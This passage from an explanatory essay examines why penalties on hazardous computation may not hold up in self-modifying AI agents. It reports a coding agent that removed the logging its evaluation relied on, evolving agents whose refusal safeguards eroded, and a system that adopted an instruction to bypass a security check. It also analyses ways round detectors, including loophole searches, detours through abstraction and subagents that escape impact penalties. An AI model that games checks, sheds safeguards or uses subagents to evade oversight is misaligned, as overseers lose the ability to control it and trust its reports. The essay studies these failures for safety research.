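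Applying the model to realistic agents needs care. In the model, utility depends on what the agent does in the world and what it observes. Running a computation therefore has to count as an action, as it did for Russell and Wefald, and a hazardous computation on somebody else's machine can affect utility only as far as the agent's observations reveal it. The model also assumes that utility doesn't depend on the modifications themselves, which may be false if trying out candidate versions is hazardous. Finally, the model's agent can evaluate its successor's policy exactly, so the model avoids the difficulty that Löb's theorem creates for an agent that must trust its successor's proofs.

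The theorem covers how later versions act and doesn't guarantee that they contain any particular code. A realistic agent may discard the penalty's code as long as its successors would still decline the simulation for some other reason. The guarantee also covers only situations that the agent reaches through its own choices. If somebody copied a later version into an unfamiliar setting, that version might lack precautions it had never needed.

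The theorem doesn't cover the rule form, because a rule-form agent turns down simulations worth +9 and so isn't optimal by its own utility function. But Everitt and colleagues discuss a very similar case. Agents that explore too little can get stuck with a wrong picture of the world, so builders may force them to explore, for instance by making them take a random action now and then. This typically lowers expected utility, and Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may modify itself to stop exploring. Forced exploration resembles a rule-form hazard penalty because it is part of how the agent chooses and the agent places no value on it, so the warning seems to apply directly to the penalty too.

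They also point out that stability has a drawback, because a realistic agent will resist the builders' attempts to change its original utility function even if they specified it incorrectly. A hazard term that set the harm at 10 when it should have been 1,000 would last just as long as a correct one.

### Agents that make small mistakes

Perfect optimisation is an unrealistic assumption, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined what happens without it in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. They define an ε-optimizer as an agent whose choice is worth at most ε less than the best available choice. Suppose such an agent can obtain between 0 and 1 unit of utility at each step. They proved that by step t, its self-modifications may have reduced the value it can expect from then on by as much as

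min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

where 1/(1 − γ) is the most that any agent could obtain.

The first term grows exponentially because of discounting. A loss of δ at step t counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start, so an agent that tolerates an error of ε at the start may accept a loss of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ later. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the possible loss is about 0.03 after 100 steps and 1.5 after 500. After about 917 steps it reaches 100, which is everything the agent could have obtained. Tětek and colleagues constructed an agent that comes close to this worst case, but they don't suggest that every imperfect agent would do so badly.

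Imperfect knowledge turned out to be less dangerous. An agent may optimise perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong picture of the world or too much impatience. It loses some utility, but the loss doesn't grow as the agent modifies itself. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step and γ is again 0.99, it loses at most 2 out of a possible 100.

The result for ε-optimizers means that a penalty in the utility function isn't entirely safe either. In the contract example, suppose the agent tolerates errors of up to 1 point and discounts by 1% per step. If it deletes the penalty and its later version runs one simulation, worth −11, after n steps, the discounted loss is 11 × 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 1 once n reaches 239. Ignoring any utility lost in making the edit, the agent could delete the penalty if it expected no hazardous opportunity for 239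 steps. It could also do so if an opportunity might arise immediately but had a probability below 1 in 11.

In such an agent, penalties that guard against remote or rare hazards are most at risk. A penalty on modelling distant superintelligences would be one of them, since a limited AI's ordinary work would seldom trigger it. Telling the agent how fallible it is might not help because, as Tětek and colleagues note, its reasoning about its own errors would be subject to the same errors.

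### What counts as an outcome

The forum post *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* presents a theorem about stability that doesn't assume the agent has a utility function. It describes a retiring leader who must choose a successor without knowing what situation the successor will face. A situation is a list of available actions, each with a probability distribution over a fixed, finite set of outcomes. The post calls an agent a *consequentialist* if its behaviour depends only on that list.

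The post also defines reflective stability in a slightly unusual way. Suppose at least one candidate would produce the same results as the leader in every situation. The leader is reflectively stable if its choice of successor always leads to those same results. The theorem is that a consequentialist is reflectively stable in this sense exactly when it maximises expected utility and breaks ties using a fixed series of further utility functions.

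The proof uses a pair of successions that offer the leader identical lists of distributions but require different choices. Such a pair exists for any agent that could have moved its results in some direction in one situation and in the opposite direction in another. A consequentialist must respond to identical lists in the same way, so it fails in one of the two successions. The agents that avoid this failure are those whose choices always go as far as possible in a single direction, which serves as their utility function. This is consistent with the fact that a satisficer would accept a maximizer as its successor.

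The implications for a hazard penalty depend on what counts as an outcome. Suppose only the results of the contracts count. Simulating the engineer then gives the agent an even chance of 70 or 50, and phoning the engineer might give it the same chances at the same cost. A rule-form agent would make the call but wouldn't run the simulation, so its behaviour depends on something other than the list of distributions. It therefore isn't a consequentialist in the post's sense, and the theorem doesn't settle whether it is stable.

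If the outcomes also include which computations took place, the theorem applies to an agent whose utility function penalises hazardous computations, and implies that the agent is reflectively stable. The post's author hopes that something like the theorem applies to thinking itself, since choosing a thought is a little like choosing one's future self. But the author lists reasons for doubt, including that agents may have preferences over the thoughts themselves.

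The theorem also assumes that the choice of successor doesn't affect which situation arises. That is doubtful here, because an agent without a penalty would think about different things and might therefore get into different situations. Stability in this sense also doesn't make a design useful. An agent that put avoiding hazards first and used everything else only to break ties would satisfy the theorem, but it would be as paralysed as an agent with an infinite penalty.

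### Keeping the purpose and changing the detector

An agent that cares about the harm has no reason to delete the penalty, but it may have a strong reason to change how it recognises hazards. Suppose it expects to make a hundred decisions like the one about the engineer. Its crude detector gives every simulation a hazard probability of 0.02, so it refuses all of them and gains nothing. If two of the hundred are hazardous, a detector that could identify those two would let the agent run the other 98 and gain 98 × 9 = 882. The agent would make that edit even if doing so reduced the gain by 5, or by 500.

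A rule-form agent would also want fewer false alarms, but it would want fewer true alarms just as much. An agent that counts the harm wants accuracy, and its builders should welcome the revision if the new detector is accurate. But if the new detector wrongly clears just one of the two hazardous simulations, the gain of 882 becomes a loss of 109.

The agent and its builders may also disagree about what counts as harm. If the agent concludes that a certain kind of simulated mind cannot suffer, it will regard a new detector that ignores such minds as an improvement, while builders who disagree will think the penalty now misses some harms. The goal-preservation argument does not rule out this change, because the agent believes it is still serving the same goal.

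Little has been written about this problem for hazard penalties, but Arbital describes a similar one for an AI that values its own off-switch. If the switch breaks, the AI might helpfully repair it. It might also substitute its own idea of what an off-switch should do, or shut itself off "extra hard". An AI that wants to stay inside a box might build a superintelligence outside the box to keep it there.

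Builders could try to prevent reinterpretation by making the utility function refer to the detector. If the function penalises whatever the original detector would have flagged, the agent will preserve the original definition, including its false alarms, and resist anyone who tries to improve it. If the function instead penalises actual alarms, the agent can avoid the penalty by switching the detector off. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out such tampering. They note that their realistic chess agent won't change its utility function but might still alter the chess program to receive a high reward without winning.

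A more radical redesign might leave the old definition with nothing to apply to. For example, the builders might design the detector to look for programs that model a person as a separate process with its own memory and goals, because that is how the agent predicts people at the time. A later version of the agent might predict people through millions of small calculations spread across its whole system, none of which is a model of anyone in particular. The detector would never raise an alarm, and neither the agent nor the builders could use the old definition to determine whether hazardous computations had stopped or had only taken a new form. An agent that still cared about suffering would have to work out again where in its own processing suffering might occur.

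Another weakness of the own-computation form is that it depends on which later systems count as versions of the agent. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) considers systems that can edit the tests they use to recognise their later states as their own. It argues that such a system has no unconditional identity over time, and that whether a later state is the same system depends on which structure one chooses to treat as unifying. A realistic agent would judge a proposed change by its original test, so it would have no motive to disown its successors just to escape the penalty. But that test may not clearly settle whether a system with a very different design is a version of the agent.

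### What self-modifying systems have done with their safeguards

Self-modifying AI systems already exist, but none of the experiments described here tested a hazard penalty; they involved other safeguards, such as refusals of harmful requests. Most of these systems also change by trial and selection, without an agent judging each change by its present utility function. They therefore provide better evidence about safeguards that a system has no goal of preserving than about the goal-preservation argument.

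Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, a coding agent that edits its own program. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites itself only after proving that the change would be useful according to its present utility function. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on programming tasks instead. It keeps an archive of agents, selects some of them to modify themselves, and adds the modified versions that can still edit code. The underlying language model stays the same. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks its best agent solved rose from 20% to 50% on the SWE-bench benchmark and, in a similar run, from 14.2% to 30.7% on the Polyglot benchmark.

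In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to fix a fault in which the language model reported using tools it hadn't used. They scored each agent with a hidden check that relied on the agent's logs. One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two modifications in its lineage. It still had the fault, but it had removed the logging that the check relied on, despite an instruction to leave it alone. Another agent scored 1.67 by making real progress. Zhang and colleagues found that agents cheated this way more often when the checking code wasn't hidden.

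The cheating agent resembles one that escapes a penalty by switching off its detector, because in both cases success depends on alarms and an edit stops them. However, it was a single agent from a run of 150 rounds, and the experiment doesn't show whether the system would have kept a safeguard that counted toward its score.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found in *Your Agent May Misevolve* that safeguards can weaken even when nobody is trying to get around them. They tested systems that change through further training, accumulated memories, new tools or revised workflows. One coding agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, spent three rounds drawing lessons from its programming work. With those lessons available, it refused 54.4% of requests in a test of harmful coding tasks, down from 99.4% before.

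In another test, an optimiser spent 20 rounds revising an agent's workflow to improve its programming score, and the agent's refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow made three attempts at each task and combined them, which could favour a more detailed answer that was also more dangerous, even though the workflow looked harmless.

Simple remedies recovered only part of the loss. When Shao and colleagues told the first agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, it refused 66.9% of the requests. Adding a safety reminder to the revised workflow raised its refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%. The programming scores had not taken refusals into account, which fits the point about indifference. The fit is imperfect because a refusal is a trained tendency of the model, whereas that point concerns code that an agent copies or leaves out.

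In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) studied agents that edit the written rules around a fixed model and keep an edit if it scores higher on a batch of tasks. The agents started with four overlapping safeguards, and the researchers ran 411 improvement loops, mostly as controlled tests of deletion. Deleting a safeguard caused almost no visible harm as long as another one still worked, so the score did not reflect the loss of protection. The loss led to harm when the researchers reused the remaining rules with a weaker model. Freezing the safety text prevented this loss, and so did testing what each safeguard contributed when others were absent. A hazard penalty that overlaps with other precautions could disappear in the same way.

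Preserving a safeguard's text may not preserve its effect. So and colleagues also ran an existing optimiser three times. It kept every safety rule word for word, but two of the three resulting systems misused credentials when combined with a weaker model. Everitt and colleagues' theorem allows the reverse case, in which the code changes but the behaviour lasts.

A safeguard that lowers an agent's score is more likely to be removed than one that doesn't affect it. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains that if a safety filter slows an agent down or rejects some of its high-scoring outputs, selection will promote versions without the filter. It adds that safety code has no privileged status in the Darwin Gödel Machine. The rule-form agent's situation is similar, except that the agent would delete the rule after working out what it loses by following it, whereas selection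 needs no such calculation.

Models seem to differ in how much they keep changing themselves. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), language models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that shape their behaviour. The choice of model generally mattered more than what the model was trying to optimise. The aim did make a difference for Grok-4, which settled on a stable prompt when its aim was happiness or freedom, but not when it was improvement. Because models differ, experiments with one may be a poor guide to whether another would keep a safeguard.

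*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), reports more recent findings. On the benchmark SEABench, agents improved at their tasks but went on to commit safety failures. In another study, researchers let a system's evaluation methods develop alongside the skills they were supposed to evaluate. After the researchers removed the fixed reference points, one measure of report quality passed almost everything. An agent that revises its own hazard detector could have the same problem if nothing outside its control tests the new version.

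Pu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, a system in which one agent rewrites another and can also rewrite its own improvement procedure. Flawed test tasks led the system to adopt an instruction to bypass a security check. Later versions inherited the instruction, wrote insecure code on harmless tasks, and kept the instruction even after further development on clean tasks. It disappeared when the researchers used tests that explicitly penalised the insecure behaviour. This was one experiment with an ordinary security check, but it fits the argument about goals, because the system restored the safeguard only after its measure of success included the harm.

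## Reaching the forbidden conclusion by another route

An agent can keep its hazard penalty, leave the detector untouched and still reach a conclusion its builders wanted to prevent it from reaching. The penalty applies to particular computations, and other computations may lead to the same answer.

An AI can reach a forbidden conclusion without trying to evade the penalty. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the AI that must predict everything except the contents of a basement. He expected many simple designs to build something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but served the same purpose, because the AI would need it to predict everything else accurately. Suppose the basement contains a freezer and the AI has to predict the household's electricity use. The load on the meter rises and falls every forty minutes, so the AI adds a correction for an appliance that switches on and off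 at that rate. One corner of the kitchen floor is slightly warm, so it adds a correction for that too. Neither correction refers to a basement, but together they contain much of the information in a model of the freezer.

### Keeping a mathematician from one fact

Yudkowsky's other example is a good mathematician that never learns whether 333 is prime. In fact 333 = 3 × 3 × 37. The builders might begin by forbidding the direct test, which is to divide 333 by each prime up to its square root, about 18.2. But even if the AI never divides 333 by anything, ordinary arithmetic gives the answer away in other places:

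- **Adding the digits.** The method called casting out nines relies on the fact that 333 = (3 × 99) + (3 × 9) + (3 + 3 + 3). The first two terms are multiples of 9 and the digits add up to 9, so 333 is a multiple of 9.
- **Multiplying.** 3 × (100 + 10 + 1) = 300 + 30 + 3 = 333.
- **Counting in threes.** 330 is 3 × 110, and the next number in the sequence is 333.
- **Simplifying a fraction.** To reduce 12/333, the AI looks for a common factor and finds 3, which gives 4/111.
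- **Listing nearby primes.** The only primes between 330 and 340 are 331 and 337.

Yudkowsky mentions casting out nines and the multiplication, and the others are just as elementary. An AI that couldn't add digits, multiply, count in threes, simplify fractions or list primes would be a useless mathematician. The builders could forbid these operations only when they involve 333, but they would have to keep adding exceptions. The digits of 3,330 also add up to 9, so 3,330 is a multiple of 9. It is also 10 × 333, and since 10 and 9 have no common factor, 333 must be a multiple of 9 too. So 3,330 needs an exception, as do 6,660, 33,300 and endlessly many other numbers. The AI would also have to avoid some simple algebra, because any three-digit number whose digits are all d equals d × 111, which makes 333 equal to 3 × 111.

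It would help a little if the AI didn't care whether 333 was prime, because it would then have no reason to look for the answer. But it could still come across the answer while simplifying a fraction.

Researchers who try to remove facts from language models face a similar problem. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) considers a model that knows a set of facts K. To erase a target fact k, an unlearning method removes a subset U of K. The model has *deeply* unlearned k if k no longer follows from the remaining facts, K ∖ U, by a given set of rules. If k is gone but the model could still deduce it, the unlearning is *superficial*. Ideally, the method also preserves as many other facts as possible.

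*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes the task as tracing a fact back to its supporting premises and finding which to cut. The premises may also survive in another form. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests whether a model can recover a fact through an alias or an equivalent description, much as "three times 111" is another description of 333.

Removing premises is more promising for facts about people than for arithmetic. If a model could work out who someone's grandmother is only by combining two facts about the family, removing either fact would block the conclusion and leave the rest of its knowledge mostly intact. The fact that 333 is composite follows from the rules of arithmetic alone, so the builders could block it only by weakening rules that the mathematician uses all the time.

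### Why the next-best option resembles the forbidden one

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* considers an agent that searches for the best option and ranks X highest. Its builders add a penalty meant to exclude everything bad about X. The agent then moves to its next-best option, which may well be the one most similar to X that the penalty misses, because whatever made X attractive usually makes similar options attractive too.

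In Arbital's illustration, an AI that aims to make people happy starts planning to give them heroin. The programmers penalise this, so the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it considers how to invent a new one. After further patches it plans to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to advertise heroin so that people will take it voluntarily. The AI eventually seems to behave well, until it becomes clever enough to think of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, by which time the programmers can no longer edit it.

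According to Arbital, this pattern is to be expected under three conditions. First, the agent is searching for anything that meets some criterion, so if one option is blocked, it moves on to another that meets it. Second, the options are too complicated for the builders to be sure they have described every relevant neighbour of the blocked one. Third, the builders can't specify exactly what they value, since otherwise they could tell the agent to avoid everything of low value. Tic-tac-toe doesn't meet the second condition, because if an agent is built to avoid playing in the centre, its builders can check every other square and confirm that none of them is equivalent to the centre.

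A hazard penalty seems to meet all three conditions. The agent searches for the computation with the highest value, computer programs are about as varied as any set of options could be, and nobody can specify exactly which programs suffer.

At least one real program has found its way around a series of restrictions. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* described how Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to hold back some of its tonnage as fuel tenders. Eurisko's designs used warships for this, so that damaged ships could change places with fresh ones from the rear. The organisers disliked the result and made the exchange slower from 1982. Lenat reported that the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. One of them favoured a damaged ship that sank itself to avoid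 slowing the fleet down. The organisers couldn't foresee the effects of a few rule changes, even though a wargame is much simpler than the set of all programs.

The post itself proposes a solution. A cleaning robot breaks a white vase, so its owner adds a rule against breaking white vases, and the robot then breaks a blue one. The robot could instead try to learn what such rules have in common and stop breaking vases altogether. Builders could similarly give an agent many examples of hazardous computations and have it infer the general category.

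The weak point, as one of the replies notes, is that an AI that prefers simple explanations will learn the right rule only if that rule is the simplest. "Don't break vases" is simpler than "don't break white vases", but if humans reward an AI by pressing a button, the simplest explanation of its rewards may be that it should get the button pressed. The examples for a hazard penalty would all be computations that the builders had recognised as dangerous. The rule "avoid what the builders would recognise as dangerous" fits those examples as well as "avoid what suffers", and may be easier to learn.

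Christiano agreed with most of Arbital's argument but thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximises something except where an ad hoc penalty applies, because such a design looks doomed from the start. He instead took the problem as evidence against designs with an explicit, directly defined goal. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives Christiano preferred would also search for a maximum once somebody filled in the details.

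The rule form of the hazard penalty fits Christiano's description of a doomed design, whoever is right about other designs. The agent maximises a utility function that ignores the harm, and the penalty rules out only some ways of maximising it. Replacing goals with rules might not avoid the problem either. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* acknowledges that an AI that cares about rules but also has some long-term goals might still find a harmful strategy that its rules allow.

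### Loopholes in a test for persons

Arbital applies the argument to nonperson predicates, the tests that clear a program only if it is definitely not a person. According to Arbital, if an agent can't use the most effective ways of modelling humans, the next-best way is unusually likely to exploit a loophole and create a mind in a form nobody imagined.

The contract example illustrates why even a very accurate detector might not help much. Suppose the detector has cleared 1,000 programs for predicting the engineer's answer. Of these, 990 are rough statistical models, which are right 75% of the time and use resources worth 1. When a rough model predicts acceptance, the risky contract is worth 0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 20 = 57.5, so the agent chooses it. Otherwise the agent chooses the safe contract, worth 50. The average is 53.75, which is 3.75 more than the safe contract, so a rough model has a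 net value of 3.75 − 1 = 2.75.

The other ten are odd programs that the detector cleared by mistake. Each contains a complete working copy of the engineer, always predicts correctly and uses resources worth 3, so its net value is 10 − 3 = 7. An agent that picks the program with the highest net value will run a copy of the engineer every time, compared with 1% of the time if it picked a cleared program at random. The search favors the detector's mistakes because the features that make these programs dangerous also make them accurate.

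The agent has no reason to hesitate in the rule form, or if its utility function penalises only what the detector flags. But suppose the utility function counts the suffering itself, and the agent can form its own opinion about the cleared programs. It would then prefer a rough model as soon as it thought an odd program had more than a 0.425% chance of causing the harm of 1,000, because 7 − (0.00425 × 1,000) = 2.75. A program that predicts a person perfectly, by a method nobody has seen before, would surely make the agent that suspicious.

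Arbital's general advice is to restrict AIs to approved categories of strategies and goals, instead of allowing everything that isn't explicitly forbidden. A nonperson predicate already follows this advice, so any loopholes lie inside the approved set. Approval works best when the builders can check the whole set, as they can in tic-tac-toe.

### General skills and narrow detectors

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a related argument in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He writes about an AI trained not to deceive its operators, but he regards deception mainly as an example of a broader problem. Two obstacles to such training were already familiar. Builders may be unable to see the unwanted thoughts, and penalising the thoughts their tools reveal may teach the AI to think in ways the tools can't read. Soares thinks a deeper obstacle remains even if the tools work.

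He begins by observing that whether deception would help the AI is a fact about the world and the AI's objectives. Training the AI to avoid thoughts about deception doesn't change that fact. Meanwhile, the builders are trying to make the AI good at finding and using advantageous facts in general.

As the AI becomes more capable, it acquires general techniques, such as simplifying a problem or looking at it from another angle. Each is useful and harmless on its own, but together they can exploit the forbidden fact. For example, the AI might translate a problem it is stuck on into a network of points and weighted links, search the network for a path to a goal, and translate the path back into a plan. A detector trained on thoughts about people may never have been applied to networks. Extending it to cover networks could damage the AI's ability to play strategy games or route traffic.

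An AI can therefore learn to avoid obvious thoughts of deception and still do its tasks well, but learning not to combine its skills in new ways would severely impair it. Soares also warns that early success would be weak evidence of safety. An AI could develop a technique gradually on thousands of harmless problems and apply it to a forbidden one only after the technique had become powerful.

The same reasoning applies to the simulated engineer. The rule-form agent still gains from knowing whether the engineer will accept the deadline, so it might represent the engineer's habits, worries and workload as a network and search it for the most likely response. A detector designed to find separate models of people would miss this. Whether the search harms anyone depends on how much of the engineer's thinking it reproduces.

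Soares calls his story fanciful and says that real AIs will probably think in stranger ways. He argues that the point still holds, because an AI must organise its thoughts somehow, and any other set of tools would have some other vulnerability. That is plausible but hard to test, because the failure of any one predicted detour would be only weak evidence against it. The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the detector stays narrower than the skills it has to monitor.

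Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, read a draft and asked why the nearest way around the block would be a translation into a network rather than something far more mundane. Soares thought this was a good question and acknowledged that he had more to explain.

Builders would get more warning if the nearest detour were mundane. For example, the agent might think about "a typical person in this job" and add details until the description fits only the engineer. A fairly weak agent could find that detour, so its builders would probably see it early and could extend the detector while mistakes were still small. This would count against the idea that trouble arrives without warning. But it wouldn't be enough to make the detector reliable, because once the mundane detours are closed, the nearest one left is more elaborate. Builders would have to close every detour before the agent became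 too capable for them to supervise.

Xu also thought that people who want an honest AI mostly plan to train it to report its reasoning faithfully, rather than simply penalise deception. Soares replied that he had met researchers at major laboratories who seemed to think the simple penalty might work. He expected shallow training in faithful reporting to fail in a similar way, since an AI may understand its reasoning but not care about reporting it.

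### Whether training could produce a lasting aversion

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on *Deep Deceptiveness* that the AI in the example was bound to fail because it applied its intelligence only to its task. He argued that if it also had an equally strong desire to be honest, and endorsed that desire on reflection, it would look for ways its plans might mislead people and be pleased to find them.

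He suggested how punishment might produce such a desire. A person who touches a hot stove comes to dislike the thought of touching it. Since wanting to touch the stove makes touching it more likely, the person may also come to dislike the thought of wanting to. That is a preference about one's own preferences, and an AI that learned in a similar way might acquire the same kind of preference.

Another commenter doubted the comparison. Touching a stove is a single, easily recognised event, but deception takes many forms, and the training signal would come from crude tests for it. The AI would acquire a set of reflexes and have to work out what they were for. The commenter expected it to treat them as obstacles to its real goals.

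Byrnes didn't see why the task should always take priority. An agent that maximises log A + log B, where A and B measure its success at two different things, will divide its effort between them and has no reason to drop either. The other commenter replied that the task and the ban on deception differ as training targets. A task such as inventing a technology is one concrete goal, whereas a ban on deception covers a large and irregular category of behaviour, and mistakes do the most damage in the cases at its edges.

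Byrnes also suggested that an AI that learns to dislike deception may come to dislike wondering whether a plan is deceptive, and so avoid checking. An agent punished for hazardous thoughts might likewise learn to avoid asking whether its thoughts are hazardous. Reward doesn't have this drawback, because thinking about how to achieve something good is pleasant. Byrnes thought that an AI could learn to overcome the habit of not checking, as some people do, and that builders might do better to reward careful conduct than to punish lapses.

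Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, proposed a detector that also checks the AI's plans for its own thinking. A plan to get the benefits of deception without technically deceiving anyone would then count as deceptive. He compared the AI to business owners who believe they shouldn't break certain rules. If somebody suggested disguising a forbidden plan as an abstract search problem and hiring contractors to carry out whatever the search produced, the owners would recognise the trick and refuse.

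One reply was that an AI finds deceptive strategies with the same search it uses to learn biology, so a detector strict enough to block that search would leave the AI unable to do much. Another was that any check less capable than the AI will eventually fail, while a check that uses all of the AI's abilities amounts to making the AI care about the boundary, which nobody knows how to do. Kokotajlo still hoped that careful early training might produce an AI that cares about the boundary, but he was unsure and found Soares's view quite plausible.

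Both sides seem to accept that a fixed detector would eventually fail against an agent that keeps getting smarter. They disagree about whether training can give the agent a concern that grows with its abilities. Such a concern looks harder to train for simulated suffering than for deception. People can often find out afterwards that an AI deceived them and use the case in training, but nobody can examine a finished computation and confirm that it involved suffering.

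Soares sees at least two solutions. Builders could make the troublesome fact false, so that the AI could ask itself whether deception would help and correctly conclude that it wouldn't. Or they could ensure that the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that exploits the fact. He doesn't think the second is impossible, but it would require a deep understanding of how the AI thinks. Builders would probably have to approve each domain it thinks in, have it flag any new combination of ideas that sharply increased its expected success, and employ many people to review the flags.

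One way to remove an agent's incentive to get around a hazard penalty is to count the harm in its utility function. The agent then gains nothing by disguising the simulation as a network if the harm is the same. Another way is to give the agent work in which the forbidden knowledge is useless. For example, if neither contract depends on the engineer, predicting the engineer's answer doesn't help the agent, so it has no reason to look for a detour. This is part of the appeal of an AI that works only on materials and machines.

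### Harmful methods and harmful conclusions

A detour can be a good outcome. The simulated engineer is a *process hazard*, meaning that the harm comes from the way the agent finds the answer. If the agent could phone the engineer instead, it would get the same information for a net value of 8, after subtracting 2 for the call, and nobody would suffer. In this case the builders want the penalty to push the agent to the nearest unblocked strategy, provided that the strategy really is safe.

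A *content hazard* is a hazard where the harm comes from the agent having the answer, so every way of reaching it is harmful. An agent can be blackmailed by a distant superintelligence whether it simulated that mind in detail or inferred the threat from a few lines of game theory. An agent that learns which mistakes its operators tend to miss can exploit that knowledge whether it modelled the operators' minds or only read their error logs.

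Some dangers belong to both categories. A simulated hostile mind might escape while it runs, which is a process hazard, and might also make a threat that the agent would be better off not knowing about. Reasoning about the mind abstractly, instead of simulating it, could avoid the escape but not the threat.

A detector for process hazards has to examine how a program works. It can ignore what the program is about, but it can't rely on labels. Yudkowsky pointed out that a part of a model marked "abstract" is still part of the computation, and the system containing it may still be sentient. The agent therefore has to check a supposedly safe route as carefully as the one it replaces.

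For a content hazard, the detector would have to consider what follows from everything the agent already knows, as deep unlearning requires, rather than examine one program at a time. Adding the digits of 333 is harmless, and so is knowing the rule about multiples of 9, but the two together give the answer. A penalty on the final step would come too late, because by then the agent may need only a moment's thought to reach the answer, or may have noticed it already.

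However, an AI might not need to combine total ignorance of the excluded subject with perfect accuracy about everything else. Yudkowsky noted that a good enough epistemic exclusion would satisfy most practical reasons for having one.

In this respect 333 is an unusually hard case. The answer is a single yes or no, so any leak reveals all of it, and a few seconds of arithmetic will produce it. Predicting how a particular superintelligence would bargain presumably takes a great deal of deliberate computation. An agent could know that such minds might exist, and even know some game theory, without coming close to working out a specific threat. Its ordinary work would also give it little reason to pursue the reasoning further.

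Keeping an agent ignorant of its operators' weaknesses would be much harder. Even a partial leak matters, because each weakness can be useful on its own. The agent also gets new evidence every time an operator corrects one mistake and overlooks another.

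## Handing the thinking to a subagent

If the agent searches a network for the engineer's likely answer, the search happens inside the agent, where the detector might catch it. In a footnote to *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares describes a more extreme way around a restraint. The AI decides it isn't smart enough to solve a problem, so it writes another AI to solve it, and the new AI is deceptive.

The builders trained the detector to detect deceptive thoughts, in which the AI considers a person's mental state and how to manipulate it. An AI that merely fails to copy the detector into a new program has no such thought, so the detector doesn't react. Soares gives this as a reason to study how to make an AI *want* to copy its limitations into its successors.

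A hazard detector has the same gap. The agent can get the engineer simulated elsewhere just by designing a program to determine whether the engineer accepts the deadline. That is ordinary software design, and the program harms nobody until it runs.

### What delegation is worth to the agent

Suppose the agent can build a subagent for 3, and the subagent can run the simulation for the usual 1 and report the answer. The own-computation form doesn't count what a subagent runs, so delegating is worth

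10 − 1 − 3 = +6

In the any-computation form, the expected harm of 20 still counts:

10 − 1 − 3 − 20 = −14

The own-computation agent delegates, as does a rule-form agent whose rule screens only the computations it runs itself. The any-computation agent doesn't. All three would rather phone the engineer, which is worth 8, so delegation is mainly a danger when the harmless options are unavailable or worth much less.

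The own-computation agent would refuse to delete its penalty, but it gains 6 by delegating. A rule-form agent might also prefer delegating to editing itself, because it gives up only 3 to build a reusable subagent but 5 to delete the rule.

### How a subagent escapes a penalty on power

The closest formal precedent comes from research on *impact measures*, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed to measure the impact of an action by how much it changes what the agent could achieve. The builders pick some auxiliary goals R₁, R₂ and so on, which can be random. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the value the agent could get for goal Rᵢ if it took action a in state s and then pursued Rᵢ as well as possible, and let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The attainable-utility penalty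 is

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent maximises R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), where R is the reward for its real task and λ is the weight the builders give to caution. An agent that gained control of a factory would become better at achieving many goals at once, so it would incur a large penalty. In small grid worlds, Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated goals could be enough to prevent side effects nobody had listed.

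In 2020 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, showed that an agent could often escape this penalty by building a subagent. In his clearest example, from a short post called *Appendix*, a robot gets a reward when it or another robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. Alcoves along the corridor contain glowing squares, and a robot that steps onto one can teleport from then on. The builders don't want the robot to gain this power, so they choose an auxiliary goal that only a teleporting robot can achieve, reaching an isolated red button.

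The robot starts two moves from a glowing square. With a discount factor of 0.9 per move, it could get about 0.73 for the auxiliary goal by walking to the square and teleporting. From one step closer, it could get 0.81, and the penalty applies to the difference. If the penalty has enough weight, the robot zigzags down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest glowing square.

If the robot also has the parts for a second robot, it can assemble this subagent without moving any closer to a glowing square. Its own ability to reach the red button doesn't change, so it incurs no penalty. It then does nothing forever, which also incurs no penalty because the penalty compares each action with doing nothing. Meanwhile, the subagent walks onto a glowing square and teleports to the blue button.

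Building a subagent would often make the agent more capable, which would trigger the penalty. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong explains how the agent can avoid this. It programs the subagent to serve the main task unless the agent starts pursuing an auxiliary goal. In that case, the subagent helps or hinders the agent just enough to keep its prospects of achieving that goal where they were. The agent never does pursue an auxiliary goal, so the subagent never has to step in, but programming it this way keeps the calculated penalty at zero.

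Researchers have considered several repairs:

- **Looking further ahead.** The penalty can compare what would happen several turns later. This fails if the calculation imagines the agent following a policy that it won't really follow, because the subagent can be restrained under the imagined policy and free under the real one.
- **Comparing with a world in which the agent never acted.** This works in part. The subagent must still avoid changing how well the agent could achieve the auxiliary goals, but it may become powerful in other ways.
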